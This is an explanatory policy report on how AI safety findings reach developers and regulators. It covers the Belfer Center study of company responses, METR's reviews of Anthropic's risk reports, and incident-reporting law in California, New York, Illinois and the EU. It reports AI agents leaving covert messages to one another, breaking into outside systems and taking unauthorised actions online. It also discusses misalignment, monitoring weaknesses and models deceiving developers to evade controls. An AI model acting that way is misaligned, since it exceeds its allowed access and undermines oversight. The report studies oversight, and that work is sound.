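Employees can be a second route for findings when a board ignores a problem or never hears about it. Schuett and colleagues suggested that an ethics board could serve as a trusted contact for employees, such as an engineer whose boss threatens to fire them for mentioning a severe flaw they found.

Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its safety policy, including anonymously. They can report to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not work under that officer, and they can take complaints about the officer to a director. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect people from retaliation (in addition to any legal protection) and to update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it does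 not have to tell the public.

The company also gives the unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees. They can compare it with the public version and object if the redactions are misleading, so there are well-informed people who can use the reporting channel. But the channel is for reporting breaches of the policy, and a dangerous decision may not breach it.

There is little evidence on whether staff use such channels. Anthropic has not committed to publishing the number of reports, and without that number an outsider can't tell whether employees have no complaints or don't trust the system. Schuett and colleagues could cite only anecdotal successes at large AI companies.

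The better-known cases involve people who went public. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for an anonymous way to take concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts. A month earlier, OpenAI had dropped terms under which departing employees could lose their shares for criticising the company. Anthropic now promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

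Even when people trust a reporting channel, they report only what they recognise as a problem. Not For Private Gain recounts that an OpenAI team noticed in May 2026 that supposedly isolated agents were leaving one another messages. The team did not understand what this meant, and two months later some of the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

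## Do developers and governments act on what outside evaluators find?

Third-party evaluators and government testing institutes have published hundreds of reports on advanced AI models since 2023. In a November 2026 study for the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to count how often companies and governments act on the findings. For 86% of the findings they classed as significant risks, they could not find an adequate public response from the company.

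### What the Belfer Center study counted

Casper and colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. Some findings need no response, such as a finding that a model could not help with a dangerous task, so the researchers picked out 211 adverse ones. Each had to rest on empirical evidence, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that could be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. The last condition makes it hard for companies to object that the evaluators focused on the wrong risks.

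The study then looked for government uptake of all 211 adverse findings, but looked for company responses only to the 179 that met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

| What the study counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 | 19% of all 1,120 findings |
| Adverse findings with documented policy uptake | 40 | 19% of 211 |
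| Adverse findings with binding government action | 1 | 0.5% of 211 |
| Significant-risk findings with an adequate company response | 25 | 14% of 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 | 86% of 179 |

An adequate company response had to be a specific mitigation proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and explicitly link it to the finding. For example, if an evaluator showed that a chatbot gives real help with a cyberattack, a later announcement that the company had "strengthened safeguards" would be too vague to count. A new filter for that kind of request would count only if the company publicly linked it to the finding.

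A reasoned refusal would not count either, because it isn't a mitigation. This makes the definition stricter than uptake, which includes a reasoned reply. Some of the 154 findings may have received a public answer explaining why the company disagreed.

The figures of 19% for governments and 14% for companies aren't comparable, so they don't show that governments are more responsive. They have different denominators, and a company had to change something to be counted, whereas 39 of the 40 cases of policy uptake involved no binding action. The figure for governments could also be too low. The US government has a secret framework for testing advanced models before release. When the advocacy group Protect Democracy asked for records about it, the government sent 132 pages that revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). If officials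 used an evaluator's finding inside that framework, researchers who rely on public documents would probably miss it.

### How much could companies have fixed quietly?

Casper and colleagues find limited public evidence that companies respond consistently in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. This does not show that companies ignored 86% of serious findings, because developers often hear of a problem before the public does and have reasons to fix it quietly. Publicising a security fix can help attackers find similar weaknesses, and crediting an outsider means admitting that the company's own staff missed something.

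Private fixes could make the rate of action much higher. If companies had privately fixed half of the 154 findings, they would have acted on 57% of the significant risks. Fixing just 65 of them (42%) would have been enough for a majority. The public record can't rule out private fixes on that scale. But companies like to advertise their outside testing, and their system cards often name the evaluators. If they were fixing most of what evaluators found, we would expect them to have taken credit for it more than 25 times in three and a half years. The true rate of action is probably higher than 14%, but we can't tell from the study how much higher.

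Several other things could have inflated the 86%. The newest reports dated from August 2026, so companies had only about three months to respond before the study came out. Different evaluators may also have found the same weakness, so that one uncredited fix could address several findings. And some findings may not have deserved action. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports widespread questions about the state of the science and about evaluators' independence.

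The opposite error is also possible. A company that credits an evaluator with a change may have already planned it, so even the 25 documented responses don't prove that evaluators caused the changes.

Outside scrutiny can also have effects before an evaluator finds anything, and counting responses to findings misses these. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In August, staff were putting together transcripts that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had requested when they noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

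Companies can publicly document how they respond to outside findings. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published by the end of that month, named the institute, described what the company thought had gone wrong and listed changes it had made. Readers can therefore connect the finding to a response, but the post also covered Anthropic's own three incidents, so it isn't always possible to tell which change addressed which problem.

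### Telling a private fix from no fix

The most direct way to learn what happened to the 154 findings would be to check company records. An evaluator with inside access could look up when each finding arrived, who decided what to do about it, what changed and whether the record of the decision mentions the finding. A random sample of 50 might be enough, since it would give the share of findings that companies acted on to within about 11 percentage points, with 95% confidence. But all the companies would have to cooperate, because those with the worst track records would have the most reason to refuse.

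Outsiders could also repeat the original tests on newer models. If the fault is still there, whatever the company did was not enough. If it has gone, the newer model may have improved for unrelated reasons. To help tell whether reporting made a difference, researchers could look for the same fault in rival models that nobody had reported on. If it disappeared sooner from the models whose developers had received a finding, that would be decent evidence that reporting helped.

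For future findings, developers could keep a public log. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standardising AI evaluation reports, recommends that developers identify the team responsible for handling challenges to their claims and publish their criteria and timelines for responding. Confirmed findings should lead to corrections or further evaluation. Without revealing anything sensitive, a log entry could state that the company received a finding on a certain date and fixed the problem, and that an outside evaluator confirmed the fix. If companies had published even that much about the 154 findings, there would be far less dispute about whether they acted on them.

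### Access, time, money and permission to publish

Evaluators can report only the problems they are in a position to find, and companies still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that carried it out and to its funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. A few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly in different developers' system cards, and some had received funding from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. A small group of foundations, companies and governments supplied much of the money. The mapping relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss other financial ties.

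Companies also largely decide who does outside tests and who pays for them, as Kalkar and colleagues note. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time, which makes their results less rigorous. In a separate paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues note that most outside evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems. Evaluators without that access may find that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but they can't see whether the company is properly monitoring the AI agents that write its code.

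Paying for evaluation is awkward even when everyone is open about it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would pay the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators in the company. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, and someone has to pay until such funding exists, but an evaluator that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be gentle. Critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, according to Curi (2026) in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*.

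Developers often have a say over what evaluators publish. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared how companies used outside testing before release. One developer had at least nine outside testers, including two government institutes. Its evaluators could publish independently, but only after the developer had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. The developer also wrote its own summary of their main findings, so anyone who read only the summary would have to trust the developer's account of its own weaknesses.

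The companies mostly describe outside evaluation as a way to check and add to their own work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says external testing helps validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says it may help confirm safety claims and supplement a company's expertise. A company that thinks of an evaluation as advice for its own decision may see no need to tell the public what it did in response.

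On 18 September 2026, shortly after several chief executives had called for embedded evaluators, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter setting out what such an arrangement would need to be credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

- **Independence.** AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. Evaluators should have full editorial control.
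- **Different viewpoints.** Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.
- **Openness.** Evaluators should be able to speak promptly and directly to the company's board and to publish their findings and evidence. Companies may redact only to protect a few critical interests, such as security and privacy, and only within a limited time.
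- **Protection from retaliation.** Companies should not sue evaluators or cut off their funding because of unflattering conclusions.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see what the company's own senior risk staff see, and be able to talk to employees candidly and one to one.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture seems to fall short of the letter's first condition, since Accenture also helps businesses adopt Claude. Even if all five conditions were met, a company would not have to reply to an evaluator who found a serious fault and explained it to the board. The signatories say their list is incomplete. Casper signed the letter, and his Belfer study recommends formal mechanisms for response, repair and follow-up like those in other industries.

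### What METR saw at Anthropic, and what it could publish

METR has reviewed Anthropic's work several times under different terms, so comparing its reviews shows unusually clearly how those terms affect what the public learns.

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without getting caught, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argues that safeguards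 such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe from less severe kinds of misalignment.

METR published its review of this part of the report on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work relatively lightweight. They had Anthropic's internal version, which contained material the company withheld from the public version, but no wider access to its systems. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

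A reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would therefore miss the most useful part of the review. If the models are safe mostly because they aren't capable enough to do great harm, that reassurance will weaken as they improve. Some of the examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers had to take the reviewers' word for this because they could not see the examples themselves.

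Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after receiving the company's comments but did not change any conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing a fairly critical review to be published, but publication doesn't show what it will do about weak monitoring. It could easily have improved the monitoring since then in response to METR's criticism without telling anyone.

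Anthropic's response to METR's reviews earlier in the year is easier to trace. In March METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It then reviewed a revised version and explained how the two reviews differed. METR followed much the same procedure in May with a section of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that AI automating research and development posed very little catastrophic risk. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to publish a revised version. This is a real form of uptake, because Anthropic corrected, or undertook to correct, what it was telling the public. It would not count as a response in the Belfer study, though, because rewriting a risk report isn't a mitigation.

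The terms improved in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. Dmytro Syzov of the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA (2026) reports that the team has six researchers, with company laptops, office space and internal tools. As Amodei had proposed in September, Anthropic can no longer block publication and can require redactions only in limited categories. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

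In November METR published two further assessments of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR had much more extensive access for these than for the October review.

| METR's assessment | What METR had access to | What Anthropic could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, 20 October | The internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions |
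| Review of the section on automated research, 5 November | The internal risk report and extensive other non-public data | Redact any non-public information | METR described the redactions that mattered to its conclusions |
| Assessment of the speed-up in AI research, 5 November | Extensive non-public data | Redact any non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

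Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, over which it had the most power, but a great deal from the November assessment, over which it had less. This is probably because the October reviewers had seen much less that was worth hiding. A promise of "no redactions" may therefore reflect an evaluator's access more than a company's openness. Anthropic said it made the November redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate safety concern, but the information is also commercially valuable, and an outsider can't tell which consideration mattered more. METR did at least publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

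The conclusions remained mostly intact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It concluded that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the point at which the company's safety policy treats AI as greatly accelerating progress.

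Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from its current models. Anthropic had moved closer to METR's position but gave a different reason, so it is hard to tell how much METR's work influenced the change.

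## What does the law require these bodies to pass on?

When an outside evaluator finds a fault in a model, the law seldom requires the developer to reply. Governments do require developers to send them certain information, and laws passed in 2026 added to the list. These laws are fairly precise about what a company must send and by when. They are vaguer about what officials must do with the information, and in the United States they rarely require one authority to pass it on to another.

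### What developers must tell California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million.

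Every frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" involving its frontier models to the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates the state's response to disasters. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or takes them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
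- The developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the fourth kind covers near misses, and only when the model was deceptive. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone, the developer would probably not have to report it. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed in September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on widening the definition to cover the loss-of-control incidents that developers had recently disclosed.

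The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police rather than the Office of Emergency Services. The report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in a "short and plain statement" and state whether the developer was using the model internally. The law does not require the developer to attach the logs or test results that another expert would need to check its account. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but does not have to.

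The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each failure to report, but only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty but face no civil penalty under the act if they fail to report. Companies need not report incidents involving models below the computing threshold, although the law encourages them to.

### What happens to a report in Sacramento

The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports that developers send. It may also review reports from the public, who can use the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A third-party evaluator seems to count as a member of the public, so an evaluator who learned of a critical safety incident could report it, but the office would not have to review the report.

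After the review, the office has no duty to investigate, reply to the developer or tell anyone else about that particular incident. The office and the Attorney General may each pass the report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the law does not list other developers as recipients. Before sharing a report, both must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The law lists no comparable risks of withholding it, such as the danger that another developer's model has the same fault.

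From 1 January 2027 the office must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the information anonymised and combined. This guarantees lawmakers some information, but it can take more than a year to reach them. Suppose a company discovers an incident on 20 December 2026. It has until 4 January 2027 to report it, three days after the first yearly report is due, so the incident might not appear in a yearly report until January 2028. Because the information is anonymised, lawmakers might not learn which company was involved even then.

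Large frontier developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries could be the most valuable documents the state receives, because companies can use a model internally before anyone outside has tested it. They are also the most secret, and only officials with a specific need to know may see them. The yearly report covers incidents and does not have to mention the summaries, and the clause that lets officials pass incident reports to the Legislature or the federal government does not cover them. The office could therefore receive a worrying assessment and have no clear legal way to share it with anyone else.

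California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from its public records law. The Legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold technical details, but a weaker reason to withhold which companies had incidents.

The public gets some documents directly from the companies. A large developer must publish its safety framework and, when it releases a new frontier model, a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, but the law doesn't separately require it to publish what they concluded. It may redact these documents for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security. If it does, it must generally describe and justify the redactions, and it must keep the full version for five years.

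### Employees have the clearest right to an answer

SB 53 requires large developers to respond to concerns, but only those raised by employees. Every large developer must run an internal channel for anonymous reports from employees who believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act. The developer must update the employee each month on the investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board are therefore partly required by law, as well as promised in its own policy.

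Employees can also take these concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and the developer may not retaliate. This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. An evaluator who works inside the company but is employed by an outside organisation such as METR probably isn't covered by the AI provisions either, even though embedded evaluators are there to look for these dangers.

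From January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly anonymised summary of employees' reports. The summary could provide the first public evidence of whether AI workers use a legal reporting channel, but it covers only reports the Attorney General has reviewed, so complaints that stay inside a company will not appear.

### Trusting companies and checking on them

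In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) assessed California's SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They describe a bargain in which companies, which have much of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. The bargain is meant to produce evidence for later policy when lawmakers could easily write the wrong rules or wait too long. They call SB 53 "a critical first step", but want California to strengthen its system of evaluation and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

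This is a reasonable defence of starting with disclosure. So far, though, California relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. The act gives the Office of Emergency Services no power of its own to inspect a model or demand further documents after it reads a report. The Attorney General can sue a company for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, but needs a way to find out that it is false.

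State officials now want to go much further. In November 2026 the Government Operations Agency, advised by four outside experts, recommended that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. It also recommended wider incident reporting and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These powers would let officials act on an incident report instead of only filing it. Lawmakers have not enacted the recommendations.

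### New York and Illinois set shorter deadlines

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. In March 2026 she signed the amended version, which is rather different from the original and closely follows California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

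New York and California differ most in how quickly developers must report a critical safety incident. New York will give them 72 hours, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. From January, a company in San Francisco may therefore have to tell New York about an incident 12 days before it has to tell California.

The reports go to New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes a new office within the department that will administer the act and enforce parts of it against large developers, alongside the state's Attorney General. The office can also make rules. That could matter more than the deadline, because officials who find the first reports too thin may be able to ask for better ones without new legislation.

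Both states allow officials to approve a federal standard for incident reporting, which developers can then follow instead of the state's own rules. Under California's law, the federal standard does not have to require any report to California. This would spare developers from reporting the same event several times, but a state that approved such a standard might have to rely on federal officials to tell it what had happened.

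Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says the law protects whistleblowers and creates confidential channels for employees to raise safety concerns. Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, says incident reports would go to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours. Sending reports to two offices provides a little of the redundancy that deliberative theorists recommend. If the emergency agency did not recognize a report's importance, the Attorney General, who can sue, would still have it.

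Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard, since developers use and sell their models across the country. That may be true for companies, but the officials who receive the reports are less coordinated. California's list of permitted recipients does not clearly include the offices in New York and Illinois, so all three states could hold reports on the same incident without comparing them.

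### Must a bad audit reach a regulator?

Illinois is the first state to require yearly outside audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). This makes it harder for a company to quietly break its published promises. But a company could fail the audit with ambitious promises when it would have passed with modest ones. If companies face consequences only for failing, they have an incentive to promise less.

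It is unclear whether auditors must report findings of non-compliance to the state. This matters because only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). If the auditor's report goes only to the company that paid for it, the Attorney General may have to learn of a violation from a whistleblower. The state could settle this before the first audits by requiring auditors to send it every such finding, with the company's reply.

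California's two audit laws of September 2026 regulate AI auditors more than AI companies. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, as CIO Dive reports. Reviews under SB 813 are optional, so a company that expects a bad result can choose not to request a review. The state therefore can't rely on this law to learn of bad results, whatever an organization must do with the reviews it carries out.

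Newsom's September order told officials to publish the criteria for these organizations by May 2027. It also asked for advice on requiring every large frontier developer to let the organizations work inside its offices, and on having them verify the documents that SB 53 requires. This verification would close a gap, because California currently collects companies' statements under one law and licenses people who could check those statements under another.

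In May 2026, Connecticut passed HB 5222, which set up a pilot. The state can choose up to five expert organizations to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Because the state picks the assessors and writes the standards, it is well placed to ask for the results, but whether it receives unfavorable ones will depend on the terms of the pilot. Virginia has so far only ordered a study of whether such organizations would be useful.

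Two proposals in Congress would bring this under federal law. A discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have independent organizations, licensed mainly by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assess frontier models for catastrophic risk. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organizations licensed through the Department of Commerce. Assessments twice a year suit the pace of AI development better than yearly ones. Congress has passed neither proposal, and a final law would need to specify who receives an adverse assessment and what they must do about it.

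### What applies now in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and "high-risk" systems, meaning those used for sensitive purposes such as screening job applicants, or built into products such as medical devices. Lawmakers have postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident much more broadly than California does. Its definition includes a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If an AI system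 illegally discriminated against applicants, that could qualify in Europe but would fall far short of California's threshold.

"Without undue delay" is vague, so the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models adds deadlines. A company that signs the code has two days to make an initial report if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. These follow-up reports are a clear improvement on California's optional amendments, because companies often understand an incident poorly in its first few days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta declined to.

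Under the code, outside evaluators' findings can also reach the regulator. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, and this must include any available reports from independent evaluators who took part in the testing, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. If an evaluator's contract forbids disclosure, the AI Office may therefore not receive its findings.

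The Act does not set the AI Office a deadline for answering an incident report or require it to take any particular action. But the Office can use strong powers, such as accessing the model and imposing fines.

### An alarm and a forum

The AI Act also created an independent scientific panel of experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or is capable enough to fall under the stricter rules. The panel has to give its reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact at the provider. It can include information it gathered on its own initiative, and can ask the Commission to request more from the provider.

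The panel could be very useful to a small evaluator, because a regulator with a few dozen technical staff may overlook one more critical report about a chatbot but would find an alert from its own official experts harder to ignore. After an alert, the Commission may use its powers to assess the problem, once it has informed the board of national representatives, but the Act does not oblige it to.

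An advisory forum includes companies, start-ups, academics and civil society groups. It can prepare opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the board asks for them, and it must publish a yearly report on its activities. The Act does not require the Commission to respond to the forum's advice, so the forum has some of the weaknesses of an advisory citizens' panel. Unlike most such panels, though, it continues to exist after giving advice and can mention a neglected recommendation in its next yearly report.

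### Europe's strongest duties have to wait

The rules for high-risk systems come closest to linking oversight bodies together. Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale, in the country where it happened. The provider usually has up to 15 days to report, but only 10 for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must immediately notify the Commission whether or not it has acted, and if the incident involves fundamental rights, it must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights.

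The same part of the Act requires assessors to share bad audit results. Some high-risk systems need approval from a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Under Article 45, a notified body that refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws an approval must inform the authority that supervises it. It must also tell other notified bodies which approvals of quality management systems it has refused or withdrawn, and share relevant information about negative results with those that assess the same types of system. These duties would make it hard for a company that failed with one assessor to start again with another that knew nothing about the failure. However, many providers of high-risk systems may assess themselves without a notified body.

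National authorities can also ask the AI Office for help when they are investigating a high-risk system and cannot get information about the general-purpose model inside it. Under Article 75, the office must supply, within 30 days, any information it considers relevant.

Companies and authorities will not have to use most of these procedures for some time. The Digital Omnibus amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The reporting duty in Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it is delayed too. The amendment did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

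In the meantime, in the EU as in California, someone who reports wrongdoing at work has a better claim to an answer than an evaluator who publishes the same information. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act. A national authority that receives a report must tell the whistleblower what it is doing about it and why, normally within three months, or six in justified cases. The directive also protects people who work for contractors, which would probably include many embedded evaluators.

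Under Article 78, European officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but this duty does not stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings. California's law permits sharing after officials have weighed the risks. The European law is written on the assumption that regulators will need to talk to one another, which is a better approach when the same model is on sale in 27 countries.

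### Early access for the US government

The US federal government may know more about unreleased models than any of these regulators, but it has published few rules for using that knowledge. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of a model at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis of October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that the result works like licensing in practice.

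A finding made under this framework is likely to reach someone who can act on it. But outsiders can't tell what companies must hand over, which tests the government runs or how it decides that a model is too dangerous. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, and the records that Protect Democracy obtained revealed very little.

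No published rule requires federal officials to tell a state regulator, another developer or even Congress about a fault they discover. If a test showed that a common safeguard fails, companies that use it might find out only if an official decided to tell them. Some secrecy is necessary, but the government could publish its procedure without publishing any results.

### Cooperation among national institutes

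Government testing institutes have their own international network, which ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and the EU, launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members have tested models together and published what they learned, mostly about methods, such as how a test's language affects its results.

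That work should make findings easier to understand across borders, which is one of Neblo and White's conditions for passing a claim between forums. But the network is based on a shared mission statement, not a treaty. If the British institute discovers a dangerous fault in an American model, the network does not require it to tell Japan's institute, or require Japan's to respond. Many of the institutes also depend on developers for access, and a developer may be less willing to share a model with one government if ten will learn about its weaknesses.

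Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement to protect it. Testing institutes such as Britain's are not regulators, so it is doubtful that this provision covers them. An institute can still warn the EU's AI Office about a model, but the office may be unable to send back confidential details that would help the institute check whether the warning was right.

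### The regimes compared

"Adverse audit" in the table includes any unfavourable result from an outside assessor.

| Regime | Who reports what, and when | What the receiver must do | What it must pass on, and what stays secret | Must an adverse audit reach a regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Developers report critical incidents to the Office of Emergency Services in 15 days, or to an appropriate authority in 24 hours if lives are at risk; large ones also send summaries of internal-use risks, normally every three months | Review developers' incident reports | Yearly anonymised summaries to the Legislature and governor; individual reports are exempt from public records law | No audit required |
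| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers report critical incidents to the Department of Financial Services in 72 hours | A new office administers the act and can make rules | Developers publish transparency reports; the office's rules may settle further details | No audit required |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; audits from 2028) | Developers report critical incidents, in 72 hours under the bill as passed; large ones undergo a yearly audit | The Attorney General can seek penalties | Large developers publish their frameworks; employees have confidential channels | Unclear |
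| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (being set up) | No developer has to commission a review | The state designates verification organizations and registers auditors | Depends on the rules the state adopts | Companies can avoid the review altogether |
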